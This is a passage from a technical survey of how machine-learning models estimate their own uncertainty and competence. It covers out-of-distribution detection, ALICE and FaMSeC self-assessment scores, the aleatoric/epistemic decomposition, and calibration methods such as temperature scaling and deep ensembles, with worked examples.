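On OpenImage-O, an older test, the best detector beat MSP by 5.5 points, but on ImageNet-OOD the largest lead over MSP was 0.9 points. MSP was the best of the nine detectors at separating images that the model labels correctly from all those it gets wrong, including every image from a new class.

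The results for Max-Logit, which uses the largest logit as its score, help explain the difference. Yang and colleagues found that it was no better than MSP at giving low scores to images from new classes, but it gave higher scores to ImageNet-1K images that the model had misclassified. The higher scores improve the result for new classes, because the misclassified images count as familiar, but they make Max-Logit worse at catching errors.

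Newer detectors also reacted strongly to harmless changes in appearance. Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich that ViM had scored as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. The model still recognized the ostrich with 98% confidence, but ViM now scored the photograph as more familiar than only 61.6% of those images.

Later work has mostly reinforced these doubts. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than chance, because the network's training had not required it to tell dogs from cats. In a larger experiment with networks trained on ImageNet-1K, they trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar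 and unfamiliar images, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones to learn from. Even this classifier could not cleanly separate the two on the harder tests. They argue that larger models, ensembles (groups of models whose predictions are compared) and training on examples of outliers don't solve the problem either.

Medical images may be especially difficult for detectors. According to *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), detectors that perform well on varied collections of photographs perform worse when all the training data come from a single domain, such as medical imaging or industrial inspection.

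Some detectors find unfamiliar inputs better than MSP does. *VOLTA* (2026) cites a newer score, based on the spread of the softmax probabilities, that outperformed earlier detectors. But it also reports that, in the literature, many detectors that beat MSP at this task are worse than MSP at separating correct from incorrect answers on familiar inputs.

### Is unfamiliarity the right target?

A user who wants to avoid errors may gain little from even a perfect out-of-distribution detector. Suppose a hospital uses a program to read 1,000 scans, 900 from its old scanner and 100 from a new one, and the program gets 5% of the old scanner's images wrong and 20% of the new one's. A detector that flags every image from the new scanner, and no others, would miss 45 of the 65 errors.

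| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old scanner | 855 | 45 |
| New scanner | 80 | 20 |

A detector that perfectly identifies scans from the new scanner flags all 100 of them. It catches 20 of the 65 errors and sends 80 correct diagnoses for unnecessary review. Its AUROC is 1 for telling the scanners apart but only about 0.61 for telling correct diagnoses from wrong ones.

Conversely, confidence can mislead engineers who use it to detect unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about which label is right from uncertainty about whether any label applies. A model may have low confidence on a familiar scan that could show either of two diseases. A model trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of them if the airplane has a feature that the model uses to tell cats from dogs.

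Unfamiliarity is a good quantity to estimate when the main danger is inputs from new classes, because the model gets all of them wrong. It also helps with choosing new training examples and warning users that confidence scores and prediction sets calibrated on older data may no longer be reliable. For catching errors in general, it makes more sense to estimate the chance of an error directly and treat unfamiliarity as one piece of evidence.

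### Competence scores

*Accurate Layerwise Interpretable Competence Estimation* (Rajendran and LeVine, 2019) combines the two in a method called ALICE. It defines a model's competence on an input *x* as the probability that the model's error *E* is smaller than a limit *δ*. The user chooses the limit and how to measure error. If the error is 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one, and *δ* is between 0 and 1, competence is the same as confidence. Other choices let the user accept answers that are nearly right.

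The ALICE score is

*p*(*D* | *x*) × Σ_j 1[*E*(*c*_j) < *δ*] × *p*(*c*_j | *x*, *D*)

It has three parts:

- *p*(*D* | *x*) estimates whether the input is familiar. ALICE computes the Mahalanobis distance from the input to each class and finds the share of training examples that are farther away, then uses the highest of these shares.
- 1[*E*(*c*_j) < *δ*] is 1 if the model's error would be below the limit supposing that *c*_j were the true label, and 0 otherwise.
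- *p*(*c*_j | *x*, *D*) is the probability of the label *c*_j for a familiar input. A second, simpler classifier, trained on the features of the first, estimates it.

If the error for the scan in the first table is the negative log of the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis, it would be 0.51 for retinopathy, 1.39 for macular degeneration, 2.30 for glaucoma and 3.00 for a healthy eye. With a limit of 1.5, the errors for retinopathy and macular degeneration are acceptable. If the second classifier gives these two diagnoses probabilities of 0.55 and 0.25, and the familiarity estimate is 0.9, the score is 0.9 × (0.55 + 0.25) = 0.72. With a stricter limit of 1, only the error for retinopathy is acceptable and the score falls to about 0.50.

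Rajendran and LeVine evaluate the score by average precision. They rank the inputs from the highest score to the lowest. At each input whose error is below the limit, they calculate the share of inputs in the list so far with errors below the limit, and then they average these shares. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random one gives roughly the overall share of inputs with errors below the limit. They average the result over 100 limits.

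In one test, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, was also shown photographs of house numbers. The score had to rank images whose true label was among the network's training classes above those whose label was not. When half the images were house numbers, ALICE reached an average precision of 0.970 and softmax confidence reached 0.816. When 90% were house numbers, ALICE reached 0.868 and softmax confidence 0.458. Without its familiarity estimate, ALICE scored 0.500 in the first case and 0.100 in the second, no better than a random ranking.

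The advantage was much smaller for a well-trained network on familiar images. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, ALICE scored 0.978 and softmax confidence 0.975. For an overfitted version of the same network, which had learned its training examples too closely, the scores were 0.738 and 0.659.

House numbers look very different from animals and vehicles, so this was a fairly easy test of familiarity. The Mahalanobis distance that ALICE relies on was among the weaker detectors on ImageNet-OOD. ALICE also assumes that a model is never competent on unfamiliar inputs, because Rajendran and LeVine saw no way to estimate its competence there from familiar data alone. They prefer to be cautious, but in the hospital example the assumption would give low scores to most of the 80 correct diagnoses from the new scanner. The score also doesn't indicate how bad an error beyond the limit might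 be.

### From single outputs to whole tasks

A robot's task may involve hundreds of outputs, and good confidence scores for each output are not enough to forecast whether the robot will complete the task. If a task has 20 steps and each succeeds independently with 99% probability, all of them succeed only 82% of the time. In practice, the steps are rarely independent because one mistake can cause others. A robot can also sometimes correct a mistake and still finish.

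Norton and colleagues therefore define proficiency for the task as a whole. For their robot that collects bolts and screws, the four parts of the definition are:

1. **The probability and extent of success:** how likely the robot is to fill the bin, and how full it will be if the robot doesn't finish.
2. **A time limit or period:** whether it can do this in ten minutes, or keep doing it for a whole shift.
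3. **A set of variations in the environment:** for instance, whether the estimate still applies if the lighting changes or someone moves the parts.
4. **The standards of the context:** for instance, whether one wrong screw in a bin is acceptable.

Norton and colleagues distinguish three increasingly sophisticated ways a robot can report on its proficiency: it can estimate the probability or extent of its proficiency (such as a 90% chance of success), measure quantities that predict or set bounds on it, or explain what causes it. One of their metrics is the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots how a system's accuracy changes as it declines more of its least certain cases.

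### Factorized Machine Self-Confidence

A prediction that a robot will probably fail is more useful to its supervisor if it includes the reason. Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC) divides a self-assessment into separate scores for different possible causes of failure. In *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2018) define self-confidence as an agent's perceived ability to achieve its goals, after accounting for uncertainty about the world, its own state, and its own reasoning and actions. They suggest a scale from −1 (no confidence) to +1 (complete confidence).

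The framework is designed mainly for agents that plan with a Markov decision process. This is a model that lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each action in each state. A program called a solver uses the model to find a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions that earns a high total reward. In their later account of the framework, Israelsen and colleagues describe five factors:

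- **Intent alignment:** how well the agent has translated the user's wishes into a task and a set of rewards.
- **Model validity:** how well the agent's model matches the real world.
- **Solver quality:** how good the solver's policy is, given that solvers usually have to approximate.
- **Expected outcome:** how favorable the possible results are if the agent follows its policy.
- **Past experience:** what the agent's record on similar tasks implies about this one.

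Their main example is a self-driving truck that delivers doughnuts through a road network while avoiding a motorcycle gang that wants to steal them. A human supervisor decides whether to send the truck. The table shows which factor they expect to change when one part of the situation changes.

| Change | Factor that moves | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| The truck's model of its movement through the road network becomes finer in time and space | Model validity | Up |
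| The solver tries out more possible futures before choosing | Solver quality | Up |
| The deadline gets tighter, or the truck has to make an extra stop | Expected outcome | Down |
| The supervisor's instructions leave the rewards unclear | Intent alignment | Down |
| The truck did badly on the same roads before | Past experience | Down |

The factors are not fully independent. A finer model has more states, so the solver may need more samples to find an equally good policy. If the truck gets no extra computing time, solver quality can fall, and the worse policy can lower the expected outcome too.

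Israelsen and colleagues have worked out detailed computations for only two of the five factors, expected outcome and solver quality. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) summarizes both.

For the expected outcome, the user sets the lowest acceptable total reward. From the distribution of total rewards the policy could earn, the method divides the average amount above that minimum by the average amount below it. Suppose the truck ends up 50 points above the minimum in 80% of runs and 100 points below it in the other 20%. The averages over all runs are 0.8 × 50 = 40 above and 0.2 × 100 = 20 below, a ratio of 2. A function then converts the ratio to the scale from −1 to +1. If the truck ended up 200 points below the minimum in the failed runs, the ratio would drop to 1, even though the truck would still succeed in 80% of runs.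 The score depends on the size of gains and losses as well as the probability of success.

To assess solver quality, engineers first run a slow but trusted solver on many example tasks. They then train a model to predict how well that solver would do on a new task. On the road, the truck compares its own solver's expected result with this prediction, so it never has to run the slow solver.

Israelsen tested both scores on 255 paid online participants, who decided whether to send the truck on each of 40 simulated deliveries. Participants who saw one or both scores got substantially better results than those who saw neither. Their reported trust rose by less, and the time they took to decide hardly changed.

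Both computations assume the other factors are ideal, meaning that the truck has understood its instructions and its model describes the world perfectly. If the model doesn't include a bridge closure on the planned route, the truck can report a high expected outcome and excellent solver quality for a delivery it cannot make. A score for model validity should reveal the problem, but model validity is one of the three factors that still lack a detailed method of computation.

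## Can uncertainty be divided into randomness and lack of knowledge?

FaMSeC divides a robot's self-assessment by possible causes of failure. Machine-learning researchers more often divide a model's uncertainty into two parts. They attribute aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin *alea*, dice) to randomness in the data, which more data of the same kind would not remove. They attribute epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge) to the model's lack of knowledge, which more information could reduce. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) links the growing interest in this division to practical applications with safety requirements. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), which criticizes the division, reports that by 2024 about one new preprint a day used "aleatoric" or "epistemic" in its title or abstract.

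Suppose the eye-scan program gives each of two diseases a 50% chance. The scan may be so blurred that it fits both diseases equally well. If so, more training scans of the same kind won't help, and the doctor needs a different test. Or the program may have been trained on very few examples of one disease, in which case engineers can collect more. The confidence score is 50% in both cases, so no one can tell from it whether to use a different test or collect more examples.

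### The entropy formula

The usual way to estimate the two parts requires several predictions for the same input. They often come from the separately trained members of an ensemble. Shannon entropy measures how spread out each prediction is:

H(*p*) = −Σ_k *p*_k log₂ *p*_k

With two labels, entropy is 0 bits when one label has the whole probability and 1 bit when the split is 50/50. The formula then divides the uncertainty as follows:

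- **Total uncertainty** is the entropy of the members' average prediction.
- **Aleatoric uncertainty** is the average of the members' own entropies.
- **Epistemic uncertainty** is the total minus the aleatoric part. It measures how much the members disagree.

The epistemic part is also called mutual information. If one member of the ensemble is right but nobody knows which, mutual information is the average number of bits about the label that someone would gain by learning which member is right. The table applies the formula to three ensembles with two members each.

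| Member 1 | Member 2 | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 100/0 | 0/100 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| 90/10 | 60/40 | 75/25 | 0.81 bits | 0.72 bits | 0.09 bits |

*JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares the first case to several doctors who all feel too uncertain to make a diagnosis, and the second to several doctors who make contradictory diagnoses. A patient would be equally unsure either way, but for different reasons.

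### A family of measures

Entropy is one way to measure uncertainty. A more general method starts from a scoring rule, which assigns a loss to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the probabilities they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) defines all three quantities from any proper scoring rule, treating each member's prediction as a possible truth.

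1. Total uncertainty is the expected loss from predicting the ensemble's average.
2. Aleatoric uncertainty is the expected loss that would remain if the forecaster learned which member was right and used its probabilities.
3. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference, which is the expected benefit of learning which member was right.

The table shows the results for the ensemble whose members give 90/10 and 60/40.

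| Scoring rule | Loss for one forecast | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | −log₂ of the probability given to the true label | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Brier loss | Squared errors, added over both labels | 0.375 | 0.33 | 0.045 |
| Zero-one loss | 1 if the most probable label is wrong, otherwise 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Log loss gives the entropy formula again. Under zero-one loss, the epistemic uncertainty is zero because both members give the same label the higher probability, so finding out which member is right would not change the answer. If the second member gave 40/60 instead, their top labels would differ and the epistemic uncertainty would rise to 0.10.

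Zero-one loss is proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who believes the chance of disease is 75% has the same expected loss when reporting 99%, because the most probable label is the same. Log loss and Brier loss are strictly proper, so they also reflect disagreement about how probable that label is.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) extends the approach to forecasts of quantities. Suppose two members forecast delivery times of 40 and 50 minutes, each with a standard deviation of 5. Under squared error, the aleatoric part is the average variance, 25, and the epistemic part is the variance of the two forecasts, also 25.

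These calculations assume that the system uses the ensemble's average prediction. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) adds a term, the deployment gap, for systems that use a different prediction. For example, if engineers deploy only the 90/10 member, the expected Brier loss rises from 0.375 to 0.42, a deployment gap of 0.045.

### The best measure depends on the task

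Hofman and colleagues compared these measures on three common tasks and found a different winner for each.

**Selective prediction** means answering only when the estimated uncertainty is low enough. To score an uncertainty measure, Hofman and colleagues sorted the test cases by uncertainty, calculated the average loss on the cases that remained at each rejection level, and averaged the results. The most certain cases remain at nearly every level and count most often, so the best measure ranks the cases with the lowest expected loss as the most certain. Since total uncertainty is the model's estimate of that loss, Hofman and colleagues conclude that it is the right measure if it uses the same loss as the task.

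They tested this with a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) on CoverType, a dataset for predicting forest type from maps. The table shows the error rate averaged over all rejection levels, so lower is better.

| Scoring rule | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.234 | 0.243 | 0.276 |
| Brier loss | 0.217 | 0.230 | 0.266 |
| Zero-one loss | **0.204** | 0.225 | 0.233 |

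Total uncertainty beat both of its parts under every scoring rule, on CoverType and on a second dataset of poker hands. This makes sense because someone who wants to avoid errors has no reason to ignore either source of them. The evidence for matching the scoring rule to the task is weaker. Zero-one loss was clearly best for reducing errors on CoverType, but on the poker data it scored 0.156 against 0.159 for Brier loss, a difference well within the variation between runs. When the CoverType predictions were judged by log loss instead, the log and Brier measures were practically tied.

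**Out-of-distribution detection** worked best with epistemic uncertainty based on log loss. Hofman and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10 and used their disagreement to detect images from other collections. For images from CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 0.860 with log loss, 0.852 with Brier loss and 0.762 with zero-one loss. Log loss also gave the highest AUROC in every other comparison they report, sometimes by a much wider margin. For example, a network trained on ImageNet with Monte Carlo dropout detected images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.969 under log loss and 0.580 under Brier loss. Hofman and colleagues caution that the ranking may depend on how the unfamiliar images differ from the familiar ones. They compared only epistemic measures, so these results don't show that disagreement detects unfamiliar images better than total uncertainty does.

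**Active learning** means choosing which unlabelled examples people should label so that each label improves the model as much as possible. On handwritten digits, Hofman and colleagues started with 100 labelled images and, in each of 50 rounds, added the 100 images the model was most uncertain about. They also tested pictures of clothing and several sets of medical images in a similar way. Epistemic uncertainty under zero-one loss generally gave the lowest error for a given number of labels. They argue that this is because a new label helps most when plausible models disagree about which answer is right. Using measures based on log loss or Brier loss also selects examples on which the models agree about the answer but differ in confidence.

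### Conflicting definitions

Kirchhof and colleagues object that researchers define "aleatoric" and "epistemic" uncertainty in conflicting ways. Suppose a model has narrowed the possibilities for a group of patients to two, that all of them have a disease or that none of them do (the 100/0 and 0/100 ensemble from the first table). Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement between plausible models, but close to its minimum if it means the number of models that still fit the data, because only two remain. Under a third definition, it depends on how close these patients are to the training data.

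The entropy formula follows the disagreement definition, which can give odd results. If a model has no information about how common the disease is and treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, its epistemic uncertainty is only about 0.28 bits, compared with 1 bit for the model that excludes every rate except 0% and 100%. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argued in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that such incoherences make the entropy-based measures questionable.

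*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) favors a formula based on variance and reports that it avoids the problems Wimmer and colleagues found, including this one. But variance orders the two models the same way as entropy, since the variance of the disease rate is 0.25 for the model with two possibilities left and only about 0.08 for the model with no information. Whether that is a flaw depends on the definition of epistemic uncertainty.

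The aleatoric part has a similar problem. Suppose engineers fit a straight line to data that follow a curve. Even with infinite data, the line will miss the curve. Some researchers count the remaining error as aleatoric because more data can't reduce it within the chosen class of models. Others don't, because a curved model would remove the error. Kirchhof and colleagues warn that engineers who label such an error aleatoric may miss a chance to improve their predictions.

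More measurements can also move the boundary. In *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a coin toss. People normally treat the result as random, but someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict it better than chance. They propose to define epistemic uncertainty as whatever an available experiment could reduce, where an experiment may be as simple as asking a user to clarify a question. This definition is clear, but the division then depends on which experiments are available. For example, the uncertainty about a blurred scan is aleatoric if the hospital has only that scan and epistemic if a technician can take another.

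### Can the two estimates be separated?

Even with an agreed definition, the estimates may not distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) applied the entropy formula to 12 methods that represent a range of possible predictions for each image. They measured the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, which is 1 if both rank the images in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

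On ImageNet-1K, the correlation between aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all 12 methods, and on CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for 11 of them. An image with a high aleatoric estimate therefore usually had a high epistemic one. Kirchhof and colleagues cite these results as evidence that the two estimates measure almost the same thing in practice.

Some correlation is natural, because ImageNet-1K contains fewer ambiguous images than clear ones, so models have less opportunity to learn about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this unavoidable part by comparing a model's epistemic uncertainty with the disagreement among people who labelled the same images. The correlation was at most 0.45, so the data alone can't explain correlations of 0.78 and above.

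Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) found in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose the five members of an ensemble each choose between two labels. If every member is certain, the aleatoric part is zero and the epistemic part can take only three values: 0 bits if all five agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two. A positive value below 0.72 requires at least one member to be unsure, which adds aleatoric uncertainty.

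For example, if four members of a five-member ensemble are certain of a label and the fifth gives it 90%, the total uncertainty is about 0.14 bits, of which 0.09 are aleatoric and 0.05 epistemic. No other five-member ensemble with two labels and the same total has a larger epistemic part. The two estimates are therefore linked when the aleatoric part is small, whatever the true source of the uncertainty. For *N* members, this restriction applies only when aleatoric uncertainty is at most 1/*N* bits, or 0.2 bits for five members. Christensen and colleagues proved where the boundary lies for two labels, and their simulations support the same result for more than two.

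Large models tend to make very confident predictions, which fall in this restricted region. Christensen and colleagues trained networks with between 4 and 41 million parameters and found that the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell as the networks grew, to about 20% for the largest. They don't think the arithmetic is the only cause. Larger ensembles had a higher epistemic share. The aleatoric estimate was often better than the epistemic one at detecting images from classes left out of training, although those images should be a clear case of missing knowledge.

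Estimating randomness and lack of knowledge separately may work better than using a formula to split one total. Mucsányi and colleagues measured lack of knowledge with the Mahalanobis distance and randomness with the entropy of a single ordinary network, and the rank correlation between the two was only 0.15. Two sets of random numbers would also have a low correlation, so this result is not enough by itself. But the Mahalanobis distance was also the best of their methods at detecting artificially corrupted images, and it was unrelated to human disagreement. However, they had trained this detector on corruptions of the same strength as those in the test, and its advantage disappeared when they made the corruptions stronger.

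*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports similar success with separate estimates. Its epistemic estimate, based on variation across an ensemble, correlated with the model's errors. Its aleatoric estimate, which the model learned separately, correlated with disagreement among human annotators where the data recorded it.

Mucsányi and colleagues ran their tests on only two image datasets, and only with models that had finished training on plenty of data. They note that the results could differ for models trained on little data, where lack of knowledge should matter more.

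### Starting from the decision

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, think that two categories are too few for all the quantities researchers want to measure. They instead define uncertainty as the lowest expected loss that a decision-maker can achieve with her current beliefs. This is the variance if she is estimating a number under squared-error loss, and the entropy if she is reporting probabilities under log loss.

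In the box game, the player's loss could be how much less she earns than she would have if she had known what was in the box. She loses $20 if she opens an empty box and $80 if she keeps the money when the box is full. If there is a 50% chance that the box contains the $100, her best action is to open it, with an expected loss of $10. At 20%, both actions have an expected loss of $16, and the best action's expected loss is lower at every other probability. Measured this way, her uncertainty is highest at 20%, while entropy is highest at 50%.

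The reducible part is the amount by which further data would lower this expected loss on average:

reducible = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after unlimited new data

How much additional data reduces a model's uncertainty depends on the loss, how the model learns, and which data the engineers collect. For example, more scans from a hospital's old scanner may do little to reduce uncertainty about images from its new one. Since nobody has unlimited data, Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend estimating the reduction that a realistic amount of data would produce.

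They regard the parts of the entropy formula as rough estimates of these quantities. In the first ensemble in this section, both members gave 50/50, and the formula classified all the uncertainty as aleatoric. But the members may have agreed only because neither had seen any relevant examples, in which case more data could remove much of the uncertainty. Bickford Smith and colleagues ran experiments with simple models for which the correct values were known. They found that the epistemic term could be a poor estimate of the long-run reduction in uncertainty when data were scarce, but that the error shrank as the data grew.

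### Where the division still helps

The epistemic term is still useful for choosing new data. In active learning, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that selecting examples by epistemic uncertainty worked better than selecting them by total uncertainty, even though total uncertainty was a better estimate of the long-run reduction in uncertainty. They suggest that the epistemic term works because it approximates what the model will learn from the next example, and active learning adds only a few examples at a time. An engineer who selected eye scans by total uncertainty could spend her budget on blurred scans that no expert can label reliably.

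Kirchhof and colleagues also accept that the division remains useful for training models and especially for choosing data. They ask researchers who use the terms to define them exactly and to say how they will use the estimates. They object to the division mainly in conversations with chatbots, where a follow-up question can reduce uncertainty that seemed irreducible.

Other researchers have tried to make the estimates more reliable. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) proves that, under a stronger form of calibration, a model's aleatoric estimate equals the true aleatoric uncertainty on average over all inputs with the same prediction. Ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee this. If half the scans in a group are labeled "diseased", every scan may be ambiguous, or half may clearly show the disease while the rest clearly don't. Two independent labels for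 each scan would reveal the difference, because they would often conflict in the first case and always match in the second.

Heiss and colleagues adjust both parts together. Their method, JUCAL, takes a trained ensemble and changes its logits with two numbers:

adjusted logits of member *m* = [average logits + *c*₂ × (logits of member *m* − average logits)] / *c*₁

The first number, *c*₁, is a temperature that makes each member more or less confident. The second, *c*₂, increases or reduces the disagreement between members. JUCAL then applies softmax to each member's adjusted logits and averages the probabilities. It chooses the pair that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on a calibration set.

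Suppose an ensemble of two models chooses between two diagnoses. For a familiar scan, the logit of the first diagnosis exceeds that of the second by 1 in both models. For an unfamiliar scan, the difference is 3 in one model and −1 in the other. The table shows the ensemble's probability for the first diagnosis.

| Scan | Before | With *c*₁ = 0.5 and *c*₂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, members agree | 73% | 88% |
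| Unfamiliar, members disagree | 61% | 50% |

Temperature scaling of the average prediction could not make both changes, because a single temperature moves all the probabilities toward 50% or all of them away from it. In tests on text classification, Heiss and colleagues reduced the negative log-likelihood by up to 15% and the size of prediction sets by up to 20% at the same coverage. In some cases, an adjusted ensemble of five models beat a temperature-scaled ensemble of 50. These gains show that confidence and disagreement often need different corrections. The gains don't depend on whether confidence measures randomness and disagreement measures lack of knowledge.

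## Is the estimate built into the model or added after training?

JUCAL leaves an ensemble's trained networks as they are and changes only what happens to their outputs. Other methods have to be in place before training begins. Canal and colleagues sort methods on this axis into three groups:

- **Added after training:** engineers leave the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) alone and adjust only the self-assessment.
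- **Integral to training:** engineers need access to the training process, for instance to train several models instead of one.
- **Intrinsic to the model:** the model itself represents uncertainty, which usually requires a different architecture.

Machine-learning papers call the first group "post-hoc", meaning after the model's training, not after the task. Canal and colleagues also give engineers the rule that only the first group is available if the model is already trained. Many engineers now start from a model that someone else trained, so for them the rule would exclude most of the methods in this section.

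### Added after training

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a temperature *T* before the softmax:

softmax(*z*/*T*)_k = exp(*z*_k/*T*) / Σ_j exp(*z*_j/*T*)

The table applies two temperatures to the same logits.

| Diagnosis | Logit | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinopathy | 4 | 0.844 | 0.629 |
| Macular degeneration | 2 | 0.114 | 0.231 |
| Glaucoma | 1 | 0.042 | 0.140 |

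Engineers choose the temperature that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on a calibration set. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made the method popular for neural networks. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the same formula to a calibration test that Cox published in 1958.

Mattei and Loureiro show that the method needs only the output probabilities, because raising each one to the power 1/*T* and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives the same result as dividing the logits by *T*. At *T* = 2 this means taking square roots, and the square roots of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 rescale to the values in the last column. Finding the best temperature takes a fraction of a second. Mattei and Loureiro also prove that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that always preserves the predicted labels,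 and therefore the accuracy.

Fitting the temperature on a small calibration set can make a model overconfident. If the model happens to label every example in the set correctly, the negative log-likelihood keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, and the model ends up assigning a probability of 1 to its top label for every input. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 so that the adjustment can never raise confidence.

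Histogram binning makes no assumption about the shape of the correction. For a program that gives each scan a probability of disease, it works as follows.

1. The engineer sorts the calibration scans into bins by their predicted probability, for example 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on.
2. In each bin, she calculates the share of scans that really show disease.
3. When a new scan falls into a bin, the program reports that share in place of the original probability.

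If 80% of the scans in the top bin show disease, every new scan in that bin gets a probability of 0.80, whether the model gave it 0.91 or 0.99. Binning therefore discards the ranking within each bin. With more than two labels, engineers usually bin each label separately against all the others, which can change which label is most probable and lower accuracy.

Guo and colleagues compared the two methods by ECE. The table shows four of their tests.

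| Data | Labels | Before | Temperature scaling | Histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.046 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.165 | 0.013 | 0.027 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.055 | 0.019 | 0.044 |
| Reuters news articles | 8 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.018 |

Binning did slightly better on CIFAR-10 and worse on the rest. *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) found the same pattern, and binning changed the probabilities too much when there were many classes. On the Reuters articles, the model was already well calibrated and neither method helped.

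Corrections more flexible than temperature scaling can do worse. Matrix scaling replaces the single temperature with a full linear transformation of the logits, which has 10,100 parameters for 100 labels. Guo and colleagues fitted these parameters on 5,000 CIFAR-100 images, and the ECE rose from 0.165 to 0.255. According to Mattei and Loureiro, later versions that constrain these parameters can compete with temperature scaling.

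All of these corrections come from a calibration set, so they can fail when the data change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite images. A temperature fitted on clear images barely changed the ECE on heavily clouded ones, from 0.400 to 0.403. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that corrections of this kind worked well under mild image corruption but could worsen calibration when the corruption was severe.

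For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, including grading diabetic retinopathy in images from different equipment and places. Adding unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration set, about one for every ten ordinary examples, improved calibration under shift but often worsened it on familiar data. With these pictures, plain temperature scaling did at least as well as a newer method designed for shifts.

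### Integral to training

Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence that training has already produced. Guo and colleagues explain that once a network labels nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. In one of their training runs, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the negative log-likelihood got worse, meaning the network classified more images correctly but assigned less accurate probabilities.

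Training penalties try to prevent this. Label smoothing changes the targets that the network learns from:

new target = (1 − *λ*) × old target + *λ*/*K*

Here *K* is the number of labels. With four diagnoses and *λ* = 0.05, the target for the correct diagnosis drops from 1 to 0.9625 and each other target rises from 0 to 0.0125, so the loss no longer keeps falling as the predicted probability of the correct diagnosis approaches 1. Entropy regularization instead adds a loss term that favors spread-out predictions. Both methods require control of the training run but add almost no computation to it.

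Roschewitz and colleagues found that, without any correction after training, the two penalties together gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. On two tasks, the ECE was half that of ordinary training, and accuracy was similar throughout. Once they applied a correction such as temperature scaling, however, no penalty consistently beat ordinary training. They conclude that engineers who can calibrate a model after training don't need the penalties.

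A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. An ensemble of five requires five training runs, five times the storage of a single network and five predictions for every input.

Monte Carlo dropout gets varied predictions from one network by leaving dropout on after training. Suppose five passes over the same scan give probabilities of disease of 0.92, 0.71, 0.88, 0.64 and 0.85. The program reports the average, 0.80. Engineers train and store only one network, but each prediction takes five times as much computation as a single pass.

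*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods using networks trained on CIFAR-10. It tested the networks on ordinary images, heavily corrupted images, and photographs of house numbers, which the networks had to recognize as unfamiliar.

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary | ECE, ordinary | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, corrupted | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
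| Single network | 94.1% | 0.034 | 55.8% | 0.323 | 0.893 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 0.021 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.884 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.007 | 57.5% | 0.206 | 0.924 |

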